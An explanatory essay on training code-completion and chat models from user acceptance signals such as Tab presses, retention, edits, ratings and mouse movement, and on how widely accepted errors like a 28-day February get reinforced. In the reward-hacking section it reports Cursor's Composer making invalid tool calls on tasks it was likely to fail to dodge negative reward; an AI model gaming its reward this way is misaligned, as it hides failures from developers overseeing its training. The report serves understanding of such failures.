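# Learning from user acceptance signals and the amplification of popular errors

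## Acceptance as a training signal

Autocomplete, code completion and chat systems produce text that a person can accept, change or ignore, and the companies that run them increasingly train their models on records of those choices. An acceptance signal is a record of user behaviour, such as a keypress, a kept edit, time spent reading or a thumbs-up, that the training process treats as approval of an output. However, people accept text for many reasons, and some of what they accept is wrong. If most users accept the same error, training can make the next version of the model more likely to produce it, and more people then see it.

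A programmer starts writing a function that should return the number of days in a month, and the editor suggests a completion that gives February 28 days in every year. The code is tidy and matches the rest of the file, so the programmer presses Tab to accept it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for an open-source reinforcement-learning framework, describes how a system can log that decision. The developers modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, so that pressing Tab sends the record "accepted=True". If the user makes some other edit, or ten seconds pass without a Tab, the plugin sends "accepted=False". Training then uses these records directly as its measure of success. The faulty completion is recorded as accepted before anyone has run the function, and the leap-year error may take years to surface. The ten-second rule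 can also record a correct completion as rejected because the programmer is still reading it when the time runs out.

### Expert labels and automatic checks

Developers can also find out whether an output is good by asking people, usually for pay, to assess it against written instructions. These judgements are called expert labels. A reviewer who thought briefly about the calendar would mark the function wrong, but reviewers' time costs money. Reviewers also disagree with one another and often have to guess what the original user was trying to do.

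An automatic check needs no human judgement when it runs. For code, the usual example is the unit test, a short program that calls a function with chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If a function that counts the days in a month ignores leap years, a test that supplies February 2028 and expects 29 will catch the fault every time with almost no effort, but a test that supplies only February 2027 will miss it. Tests therefore depend on which cases their author thinks to include. Most ordinary prose has no equivalent check.

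Expert labels and tests can be wrong, but they are at least attempts to establish correctness. A press of Tab shows only that a particular person, with whatever attention they had to spare, was willing to continue with the suggested text in place.

A thumbs-up looks closer to an expert label than a keypress made while typing, because the user has to stop and click, whereas the keypress is often not deliberate. But the button usually comes with no instruction to judge accuracy. Users may click it because the answer was useful, quick or kind, or because it agreed with what they already thought. People also tend to ask questions whose answers they do not know, so they are poorly placed to grade the reply. The rating therefore usually includes no explicit judgment about truth, and a developer who wants one has to infer it.

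The acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users accept, is the simplest summary of these signals, but it depends on more than the quality of the suggestions. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) ran a code assistant with professional developers for two months and varied how long it waited before showing suggestions. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to each developer's recent behaviour. Blind rejections, in which the developer dismissed a suggestion without reading it, fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Because a change in timing nearly quadrupled acceptance, anyone who reads a rise in the acceptance rate as a rise in correctness has to rule out such causes first.

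### The vocabulary of training

Most of these systems use some form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The calendar function can illustrate most of the field's terms for the parts of this process.

The policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs in a given context. After the first line of the function, for instance, it might give 30% probability to the version with a 28-day February and 20% to a version that handles leap years. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, and here it comes from user behaviour. In the simplest case, a completion gets a reward of 1 if the user presses Tab and 0 otherwise.

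Users can respond only to outputs they have seen. Some developers therefore build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how users would respond to an output. It could give a high score to a new version of the calendar function because users accepted code that looked similar. A reward model will tend to reproduce its users' blind spots along with their good judgement, since their responses are its only information about what is right.

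On-policy data come from the same version of the model that the developer is updating. If a developer is updating Tuesday's model, users' responses to Monday's model are not on-policy. To collect on-policy data, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, gives users new versions of its completion model throughout the day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

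A KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) is a term in the training objective that grows as the updated model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before this training began. If an update would raise the probability of the 28-day version from 30% to 95%, the penalty offsets part of the gain in reward, and the probability settles below 95%. Because the penalty depends on distance from the reference model and not on whether an output is correct, it slows moves towards correct outputs as well as moves towards errors. If the reference model already favoured the error, the penalty helps to preserve it.

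Reward hacking means raising the reward without delivering what it was meant to measure. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a clear case from Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Training at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

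The user saw the code with the 28-day February and accepted it, so no such trick was involved. Reinforcing that code counts as reward hacking if the developer meant the reward to measure correctness, because the reward rose without the code becoming correct. It doesn't count if the developer only wanted code that users accept.

### Typed, accepted and correct

A system that completes people's text could be designed to produce what users type, what they accept or what is correct. These are often the same, which makes them easy to confuse.

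Acceptance is a better training signal than typed text only as far as users can recognise the right answer when they see it. For example, many people spell "accommodation" with one "m", and a keyboard trained to predict what users type will offer the misspelling about as often as they produce it. A keyboard trained on acceptance may do better, because plenty of people who would have typed the misspelling will accept the correct spelling when it is offered, which gives the model information that the raw text did not contain. But many of the same people will also accept the misspelling if it is offered, because they do not notice the error.

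A popular error is an incorrect output that users accept at least as often as the correct one. Suppose that users accept the 28-day version of the calendar function 40 times in every 100 showings, and the leap-year version, which is longer and looks fussier, 35 times. The 28-day version is then a popular error, and a reward based only on acceptance will favour it. Now suppose that a completion contains a misspelt variable name, which the editor underlines in red, and that users accept it 5 times in 100. This error is unpopular, so the acceptance signal pushes the model away from it. The case for these signals depends largely on how many errors users can spot, which will differ between kinds of task.

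Developers sometimes conflate the three aims. Jackson and colleagues write that a low accept rate for Cursor's completions means "we're showing too many incorrect suggestions". In context, "incorrect" seems to mean a poor match for what the user was about to do. They add that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning could not always predict the user's next action, and that it should show nothing when it can't. Predicting the next action is a reasonable goal for a tool meant to save keystrokes, but a tool can achieve it by completing a bug that the programmer was about to write.

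### From click logs to language models

Search companies faced the same problem two decades earlier. They could not pay people to judge every page for every query, but their servers recorded which results users clicked. In 2002 Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, published a method for using these logs to train a search engine to rank results. If a user skipped the first two results and clicked the third, Joachims inferred only that this user preferred the third to the two above it, not that the third was good. In later eye-tracking experiments, he and several colleagues found that people favoured results near the top of the page partly because of their position, even when the experimenters had secretly reversed the order. Clicks were therefore useful evidence of relevance, but they also reflected the engine's existing ranking.

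Developers used the judgments of paid labelers to train the first widely used chat assistants. The labelers compared pairs or small sets of answers, and a reward model learned from their choices. Signals from ordinary users became available in bulk once the products had large audiences.

Developers of code-completion tools seem to have first used acceptance to decide when to show a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found a small statistical filter inside GitHub Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The filter used 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. The meaning of the score is not public, but their best guess is that it estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. Such a filter doesn't change the underlying model, whereas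 Cursor now trains its completion model on users' responses. Developers of chat assistants have also moved toward training on user responses, most visibly in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Why developers want these data

The sheer quantity of acceptance data is a strong reason to train on it. Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and Jackson and colleagues report that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The number of accept-or-reject decisions must be smaller, since the editor shows a suggestion only when the model is confident enough, but no team of paid reviewers could make even a small fraction as many. The data also costs little to gather, because users generate it as they work.

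Acceptance signals also come from real tasks, which may be the best argument for using them. Developers train coding agents mostly in simulated environments, and the Composer team notes that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Real users have half-finished projects, unstated preferences and deadlines. They also know what they meant, which an outside reviewer often does not. The team also argues that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The conclusion follows, but the condition is hard to meet, because a user who wants correct code can still press Tab on code that is wrong.

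GitHub makes a similar case from its own experience. Its first models learned from publicly available data and hand-crafted code samples. It then added interaction data from Microsoft employees and saw what it calls meaningful improvements. The only example it names is a higher acceptance rate in several programming languages. From this, it expects data from a wider range of developers to make suggestions more accurate and secure. The acceptance rate is weak support for that expectation, because the experiment with delays showed that it can change greatly for reasons unrelated to accuracy or security.

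### Data policies in 2026

GitHub's current policy, in effect since 24 April 2026, allows the company to train on the interactions of people on the individual plans (Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+) unless they opt out. The data it may collect includes outputs that the user accepted or modified, thumbs ratings, prompts, and the code around the cursor. The policy excludes Business and Enterprise customers and the stored contents of private repositories, but code from a private repository can enter the training data if Copilot processes it while the owner is working. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* extend the permission to affiliates such as Microsoft, bar outside model providers from using the data for their own training, and note that the list of covered products may grow.

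This reversed the earlier default. Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals* had stated that neither GitHub nor its affiliates would train AI models on users' prompts or suggestions by default. The new default was still in place on 11 August 2026, when the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, reviewed the terms. Later that month, GitHub (2026) announced that, no earlier than 28 September, it would begin keeping chat data from its website for the life of the account instead of 28 days. The announcement does not change the training policy.

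Other large providers have similar arrangements but ask users in different ways. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which tracks vendors' published terms, found that 15 of 27 tools trained on user data by default when it last checked on 2 December 2026, including ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot. It also counts Anthropic's Claude among the 15, although Anthropic describes training on user data as the user's choice. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced that choice for users of its consumer plans, including their sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. The reasons it gave for taking part were better coding, analysis and reasoning, and more accurate detection of harmful content. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions when a user has switched Privacy Mode off.

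These policies set out what companies may do with the data, but not how much weight, if any, acceptance has in training a given model. A company could train a model to imitate accepted completions, use acceptance as a reward, or only track it as a statistic.

The terms often set separate rules for ratings. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) explains that when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on this feedback. According to Google's Gemini notice, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, turning off activity storage keeps a user's future chats out of training unless the user chooses to send feedback. The code editor Zed goes further, treating the rating itself as the opt-in and storing only conversations that the user has rated. This protects people who never rate, but it also means that the conversations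 Zed can learn from come only from users who felt strongly enough, or had enough time, to click.

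## What each user signal records

Ratings are the rarest of the signals these policies cover. Most of what a company logs is a by-product of people using the tool, and each kind of record is affected by things other than the quality of the output.

### Accept and reject keys

According to *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Copilot stores the time, the action, the suggestion and the prompt behind it whenever it shows a suggestion and again when the programmer accepts or rejects it. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing a keyboard shortcut. If they keep typing instead, the system logs a rejection, even though they may only have been busy.

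Microsoft's VS Code editor records whether a suggestion was accepted, rejected or ignored, and counts it as rejected only if the user explicitly rejects it. For an ignored suggestion, it also records whether what the user typed differed from it and whether a newer suggestion replaced it. Users can also accept part of a suggestion, by the word or by the line. A developer who reduces these signals to a single yes or no loses most of the information about why a suggestion failed.

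Every suggestion shown on screen produces a record, so acceptance signals are very common. Accepting a suggestion takes little effort because wrong code is easy to delete, and programmers often accept code before thinking about it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) divided programmers' sessions with Copilot into labelled states. Programmers accepted 34% of suggestions on average, but only 12% while thinking about new code to write and 98% while putting off checking the suggestion until later. Some accepted unchecked code to see it with the editor's highlighting, and others to find out where Copilot's suggestions would lead.

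When programmers do check suggestions, they often check quickly. Participants in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) compared suggestions with the shape of the code they had in mind, and seemed to take in the control flow (the loops and branches) before the data and the logic. A function that always gives February 28 days has the shape that a programmer who has forgotten leap years would expect. Acceptance can still be informative, because people can sometimes recognise correct code that they would not have written. One participant in the same study saw Copilot write a check that they "probably wouldn't have remembered" on a first attempt.

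*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a VS Code extension that shows two completions from different models and logs which one the programmer accepts. Users were less likely to accept a completion the longer they had to wait for it, so a slow model can lose to a fast one that writes worse code.

GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* tells managers that a high acceptance rate indicates "relevant and useful" suggestions. Relevance is a fair inference, since few programmers accept code unrelated to their task, but the code's usefulness depends on what happened to it after it was accepted.

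### Retention, edits and later keystrokes

Retention, which GitHub and Cursor both track, measures how much of the accepted text is still there after a set time. This corrects one fault of acceptance counts, which record a suggestion as a success even if the user immediately deletes it. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of novice programmers using Copilot, describes people who accepted suggestions without reading them carefully and deleted them straight afterwards.

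Each accepted suggestion gives one retention record, which shows whether the text is still there after a set interval. Text can survive for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as nobody rereading it or other code depending on it. Users also delete good text when their plans change. A short interval catches only the errors that users notice at once. For example, a calendar function that fails on 29 February would pass any retention check that ended before that date. A longer interval also includes more deletions that have nothing to do with errors.

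Edits record more detail than acceptance alone, because comparing the accepted text with the final text shows what the user changed, though not why. A programmer may be fixing a bug or renaming a variable to match the rest of the file. In *Grounded Copilot*, one participant took code that handled one case and changed it to handle another, so they edited the suggestion because it was useful. An unedited suggestion may still contain errors that the user didn't notice.

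Users can also accept a suggestion by typing it themselves. Some of the novices typed out Copilot's suggestion, often character for character, without pressing Tab. One did this for a loop, pressed Tab for its contents, and then typed out the next loop by hand. The novices may have been uneasy about inserting large amounts of code they had not written. A system that treats continued typing as rejection could log a rejection of code that the user reproduced in full. VS Code records whether the typing differed from the suggestion, which would help to separate these cases from actual rejections.

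### Reading time and mouse movement

Chat assistants have no equivalent of pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, so some researchers have looked for signals in how people read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) recorded 59 crowd workers as they questioned language models about topics from Wikipedia. In each of the dataset's 1,336 tasks, the worker asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds. In about half of the tasks, workers saw answers from two models side by side and chose the better one. In the rest, they saw a single answer and compared it with the previous one. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

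Mouse-movement data is plentiful because every reader who uses a mouse produces it, but much of it reflects the page's layout. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. The mouse followed their eyes closely on longer answers, because they had to move it into the text box to scroll, but the two were only weakly related on short answers. Some people read steadily to the end, others kept going back, and a few barely read the answer.

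Workers' mouse and gaze behaviour still carried information about their preferences. They tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further into them. Reward models that used only the text correctly predicted a worker's choice between two answers about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 64% when it also used the mouse and gaze data. It reached 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data, so the mouse data contributed more.

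Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models by direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on the text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on the mouse-based predictions by 0.35. Adding the gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the classifier had fitted noise in the webcam estimates. Training on the workers' own stated choices raised the score by 0.11. This last figure is not quite comparable with the others, because the training gave extra weight to confident predictions and the stated choices came with no measure of confidence.

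A gain of a third of a point from one automatic judge is modest. The team also had workers look up claims online to check answers to 30 prompts from one of the eight models. The workers rated answers higher overall after the model was trained on the combined mouse and gaze data, but the improvement in factual accuracy was too small to rule out chance. The reward model also needs a record of someone reading the answer, so it can't score text that nobody has seen.

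The choice of topics is a bigger problem for using the result as evidence about correctness. Workers picked from subjects the researchers had selected because people would have heard of them but not know them well. The researchers add that the models' answers usually had no errors obvious to such readers. The workers' preferences are therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and predicting them better does not make them stronger evidence. If a worker lingered over a fluent but false answer and preferred it, the reward model would be accurate if it predicted that choice.

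### Copying

People usually copy an answer to use it somewhere, so copying seems a stronger signal than reading, but they also copy text to test it or to ask someone else what is wrong with it. Whether a copy is recorded can also depend on the method. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance, along with inserting code at the cursor or applying it to a file, but does not count Ctrl+C. If two programmers copy the same code into the same file, one with the button and the other with Ctrl+C, only the first is recorded as having accepted it.

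Users often copy some kinds of answer and rarely copy others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of users who copy a good factual answer into their notes but seldom copy anything from an open conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

### Follow-up messages

What the user types next can be much more informative than a click. A developer who reads "Could you label the y-axis?" can infer that the first plot probably lacked a label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where people compare models, and WildChat came from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. They read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first in each. A message counted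 as feedback if it praised the answer, rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information.

By that definition, feedback is very common. It appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS, and was even more frequent later in the conversation. Praise was rare, since satisfied people mostly moved on. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to detect feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false positives.

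Praise was also a poor guide to good behaviour. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for answers it should have refused to give. A developer who simply reinforced praised answers would reinforce some of those.

Training on the messages gave mixed results. The team asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, the model Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when the rewrites used the complaints and 6.38 when they didn't. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it scored lower with the complaints (23.4) than without them (28.0), compared with 26.0 before training. One explanation the paper offers is that WildBench requests are already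 clear, and a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said follows clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem is largely in the scoring. They took 500 good answers, made four faulty versions of each, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and had models revise all 2,000 with and without a message explaining the error. The message raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. Real complaints raised the share from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Another language model also compared the two revisions of the real answers. When only the revision that used the complaint had addressed it, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for the large model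 and 54% for the small one, and seemed to favour changes of style.

This is a good reason to distrust automatic judges, which Liu and colleagues relied on throughout, but it is weaker evidence that users are right. In the planted-error experiment, the model that inserted the error also wrote the user's message, so the simulated user always had the answer. For the real complaints, a revision succeeded if it addressed what the user had said. Giving in to a user who wrongly insisted on a 28-day February would therefore have counted as a success. The automatic measure of success also agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations, though it agreed well on the planted errors.

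Many complaints don't point to errors. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan is adding a fact about themselves to a request that the recipe may have answered well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that 47.9% of the feedback in their sample applied to everyone who might ask the same question. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a model to split follow-up messages into separate points. About 19% of the points named something that any valid answer needed, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no reliable direction for improving the original answer. In a related check, feedback was fully usable in 50% of tasks with real users and 97% of tasks with simulated users. Methods that look good with simulated users may therefore do worse with real ones.

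### Thumbs and emoji

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Asking for ratings more often can make people less satisfied with the product.

Users may also rate a response out of politeness, for example by clicking a heart to say thank you or goodbye. This matters for systems such as Meta's that have used Love reactions in training. A thumbs-down gives little detail about what was wrong. In a test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, telling a small model only that its answer contained a problem raised its rate of fixing planted errors by about 10 percentage points. Explaining how to fix the error raised it by 32 points.

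### Silence and unequal response rates

Wang and colleagues describe two statistical problems that clicks, copies and ratings share. First, a user may be delighted with an answer and do nothing, so a lack of response does not indicate rejection. Second, some kinds of output are more likely than others to draw a response, so a difference in the number of clicks may be weak evidence of a difference in approval.

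Suppose an assistant gives users 10,000 code snippets and 10,000 prose explanations, and users like half of each. They click to approve 4% of the snippets they like and 1% of the explanations they like. The log then shows 200 approvals for snippets and 50 for explanations, or raw approval rates of 2% and 0.5%. A reward model that treats silence as dislike would estimate that users like snippets four times as often as explanations.

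The propensity is the chance that a pleased user responds. A developer who knows it can estimate approval by dividing the click rate by it. For snippets, 2% divided by 0.04 is 50%, and for explanations, 0.5% divided by 0.01 is also 50%. Each click on a snippet then stands for 25 pleased users, and each click on an explanation for 100. These large multipliers magnify mistakes. Ten accidental clicks on explanations would raise their estimated approval from 50% to 60%, and a developer who believed their propensity was 2% when it was 1% would estimate approval at 25%.

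### Estimating approval and propensity together

Developers rarely know the propensities. Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, a method for learning them from the log while also learning approval. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user both likes it and is inclined to act, with copying standing in for any positive response. This gives four possible groups, only one of which the log can identify with certainty. Using the numbers above, and clicks instead of copies, the groups are as follows.

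| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Click in the log | Share of snippets | Share of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2% | 0.5% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 2% | 0.5% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 48% | 49.5% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 48% | 49.5% |

One model estimates the chance that a user likes an answer, and another estimates the propensity. From these, ImplicitRM works out how likely each silent case is to belong to each of the three silent groups. A snippet without a click has a 48/98, or 49%, chance of being one that the user liked. The method then trains the approval model on fractional labels. If w is the estimated probability that the user liked an answer, and p is the approval model's prediction, the training loss for that answer is

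−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)].

The 2% of snippets with a click have w = 1, and the 98% without one have w = 0.49. The average w is therefore 2% × 1 + 98% × 0.49, or about 50%, which matches the true rate. The procedure trains the propensity model with a matching loss and alternates between re-estimating the groups and updating the two models.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would compute if every user's opinion were visible. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to be correct, which is hard to ensure because, for any one kind of answer, the log gives only the product of approval and propensity. A 2% click rate could come from 50% approval with a 4% propensity, or from 4% approval with a 50% propensity. If the first pair is true but the models start from the second, a silent snippet gets w = 0.02,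 the average estimated approval stays at 4%, and training doesn't correct the error. Telling the pairs apart requires something beyond the log, such as outside evidence about propensities or assumptions about which features of an answer can affect them.

The experiments avoid part of this difficulty by simulating the feedback. The team took three public datasets with explicitly labeled answers, randomly chose which approved answers would draw a visible response, and hid the other labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, predictions from a reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 55% of the variation in the true labels, and ImplicitRM's explained 79%. On HelpSteer, a helpfulness dataset, the figures were 12% and 31%. The team varied the share of approved answers that drew a response but went no lower than 10%, and ratings in real products may well be rarer. The method also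 treats every positive response as approval, although the paper notes that real users misclick.

### Position and randomised display

Position bias is the same problem, except that it involves the chance that a user reads an output instead of the chance that they click. Suppose a screen shows one answer above another. Users read the upper answer 90% of the time and the lower one 30% of the time, and they copy either answer half the time they read it. They therefore copy the upper answer in 45% of showings and the lower one in 15%. Dividing each copy rate by the chance of reading gives 50% for both.

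Estimating who reads what is hard, and it is often easier to choose the order of the answers at random. Each answer then spends half its time on top and averages 30%, so the comparison is fair, even though both figures understate how many readers would copy the answer. Copilot Arena randomises the order of its two completions for this reason. It also makes them look alike, because pilot tests suggested that a difference in appearance was likely to confuse people.

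*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only the cases in the Copilot Arena logs where the programmer accepted the second completion, since people may accept the first without looking at the other. The remaining choices are probably more considered, but the filter also removes every case in which someone read both and rightly chose the first.

Randomising the order of answers is not always possible. When workers in the mouse study compared an answer with the previous one, 70% of their judgments favoured the current answer. The later answer may have been better because the worker had asked a sharper question, or the worker may have preferred it only because it was fresher in their mind. The researchers discarded some of those judgments to balance the data, but this doesn't show which ones came from recency.

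Random choice also makes some of the propensities known. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, considered hospital software that warns doctors when a laboratory test has a predictable result. If doctors then skip the test, its result never enters the records. The remaining tests are the hard cases, and in simulations the software's measured accuracy fell up to 20% below its true level. They proposed that the software withhold a random share of its warnings. If it withholds 5%, each of those cases counts 20 times, and the estimate recovers the true accuracy without having to guess which doctors heed warnings. A developer of an assistant can likewise randomize what to show and where, but not who will click, so the click propensities are still estimates.

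Even a perfect correction would recover only what users would approve, which may still be wrong. It can also move an error above a correct answer that ranked higher in the raw counts. Suppose that 60% of users like a mistaken prose explanation and 50% like a correct code snippet that answers the same question. With the earlier propensities, the correct snippet leads in the raw log by 2% to 0.6%. After correction, the mistaken explanation leads by 60% to 50%, and a reward model trained on the corrected figures will score it higher.

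## How user responses become a training update

A logged response affects a product only after a developer decides how to use it. The most cautious use changes only which of the language model's suggestions appear on screen. Other uses change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output probabilities.

### Deciding when to show a suggestion

A display filter estimates the chance that a user will accept a suggestion and hides the suggestion if that chance is too low. It is trained on past suggestions, each labeled with whether the user accepted it.

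Parth Thakkar's *copilot internals* describes the filter he found in early Copilot, a logistic regression small enough to read by eye. It added up a weight for each feature and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. An opening parenthesis just before the cursor had a weight of 0.932, and a closing one had a weight of −0.999. All else being equal, the odds implied by the score were therefore about seven times higher after an opening parenthesis, where the programmer has clearly not finished, than after a closing one. If the score fell below 0.15, the extension did not send a request to the language model. The filter ran before any suggestion existed, so it could not take errors in the suggestion into account.

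*When to Show a Suggestion?* works out where the cut-off should be if the aim is to save the programmer's time. Let V be the time spent checking a suggestion and L the time spent waiting for it. With probability p the programmer accepts it and spends time E editing it. Otherwise they spend time W writing the code themselves, as they would have done with no suggestion. Showing the suggestion saves time when

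V + L + pE + (1 − p)W < W,

which rearranges to p > (V + L)/(W − E). If checking takes 2 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10, the cut-off is 3/20, or 15%.

The editing time E could in principle include the time spent finding and fixing a bug, but the researchers could not estimate these times well. Their best predictor of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so they built a filter that uses only the chance of acceptance. A leap-year bug that surfaces two years later therefore does not affect the filter's decisions.

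They trained and tested the filter on logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. At one setting it would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6% without improving any of the suggestions, though the researchers expect the higher figure to be an overestimate.

When users accept a wrong output, that acceptance becomes a label in the filter's training data. In the earlier example, users accepted the 28-day calendar function 40% of the time and the leap-year version 35% of the time. A filter with a 15% cut-off would show whichever version the model wrote, while one with a 38% cut-off would show only the wrong 28-day version. A filter cannot write a better answer. It can hide errors that users tend to reject, but it cannot hide a popular error without also hiding the correct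 answer.

Developers can also use the acceptance predictor to choose among several suggestions. The same researchers tested this on 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off at every point and had the predictor rank the pieces. When the prompt already included some of the solution, the top-ranked piece came from the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was just the first token (a word or part of one). This may be because the start of a solution is more likely than the whole to match what the programmer wants. The predictor had also learned only from Copilot's suggestions, and if those were short, that could explain the result too.

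GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem in the product. The company had optimised the original Copilot for acceptance rate and realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. This discourages trivial suggestions, but a long function with an unnoticed error also scores well on the new measure.

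### Copying what users kept

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model to reproduce chosen examples. Here each example consists of a context x and the text y′ that the user ended up with. Training lowers the loss

−log π(y′ | x),

where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model gives to that text in that context. The result is a model more likely to write what users kept. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse the case in which y′ is the user's edited version of the model's output y. If the user changes nothing, y′ is the same as y.

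An error that the user leaves alone therefore becomes an example for the model to imitate. The 28-day function counts as much in training as one that another user carefully corrected. Fine-tuning counteracts the error only to the extent that some users rewrite it.

Misra and colleagues point out that a developer can use the same log in two other ways, by treating the edited text as preferable to the original or by treating the amount of editing as a penalty. These methods have different consequences for an error that nobody edits.

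| Use of the log | Effect of an edit | Effect of an unedited error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the final text | The edited version becomes more likely | The error becomes more likely |
| Prefer the edit to the original | The edited version gains on the original | None, because the two texts are identical |
| Minimise the cost of editing | Outputs that need many edits become less likely | The error gets the best possible score, a cost of zero |

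The paper defines the ideal policy as the one that best combines low editing cost with closeness to the original model. It proves that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, preference training and cost minimisation can come as close to this policy as desired. Its guarantee for copying leaves a gap that more data does not close, and the gap can be larger when the original model is further from the ideal or when users are less likely to edit an output into its best form. The proofs are about reducing edits, and users may leave an answer unedited because it is right or because they did not notice that it was wrong.

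In the experiments, a language model played the user and edited emails and summaries to fit hidden style preferences, such as brevity or bullet points. Some simulated users applied every preference in each edit, and others applied only a few. Before training, the summaries needed edits equal to about 95% of their length. Training the model to copy the thorough users' edits reduced this to 54%, but copying the partial edits reduced it only to 93%. Training with a preference loss instead gave 108% for thorough edits and 83% for partial ones, and combining the two losses gave 21% and 36%. Copying therefore works better when users correct everything. A factual error that users miss is like a fault that the partial editors left in, except that every user may miss the same error.

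Zed's *how we developed zeta2* describes training a small model to copy a larger one instead of copying users. Zed collects starting points, such as the cursor position and recent edits, from users who opt in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then predicts the next edit, and Zed trains the small model on roughly 100,000 of these predictions. This keeps users' mistakes out of the training targets but lets in the larger model's mistakes. Early on, for example, Sonnet tended to delete characters that the user had just typed, as if they were typos. User acceptance still influenced which model people received, because Zed used the acceptance rate as its main signal when it released the new model to a small group and then to everyone.

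### Cursor's reward rule

Supervised fine-tuning has no direct way to use a rejection. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, can give a rejected output a negative reward, which makes the model less likely to produce it.

Jackson and colleagues explain the reward for Cursor Tab with a simplified example. Suppose that the developer wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

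0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, exceeds 0.25. Since showing nothing earns 0, a model that maximises expected reward will show suggestions only above that threshold. More generally, a reward of A for an accept and −B for a reject puts the threshold at B/(A + B), so rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would set it at 40%. Cursor needs no separate filter, because the completion model learns both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing.

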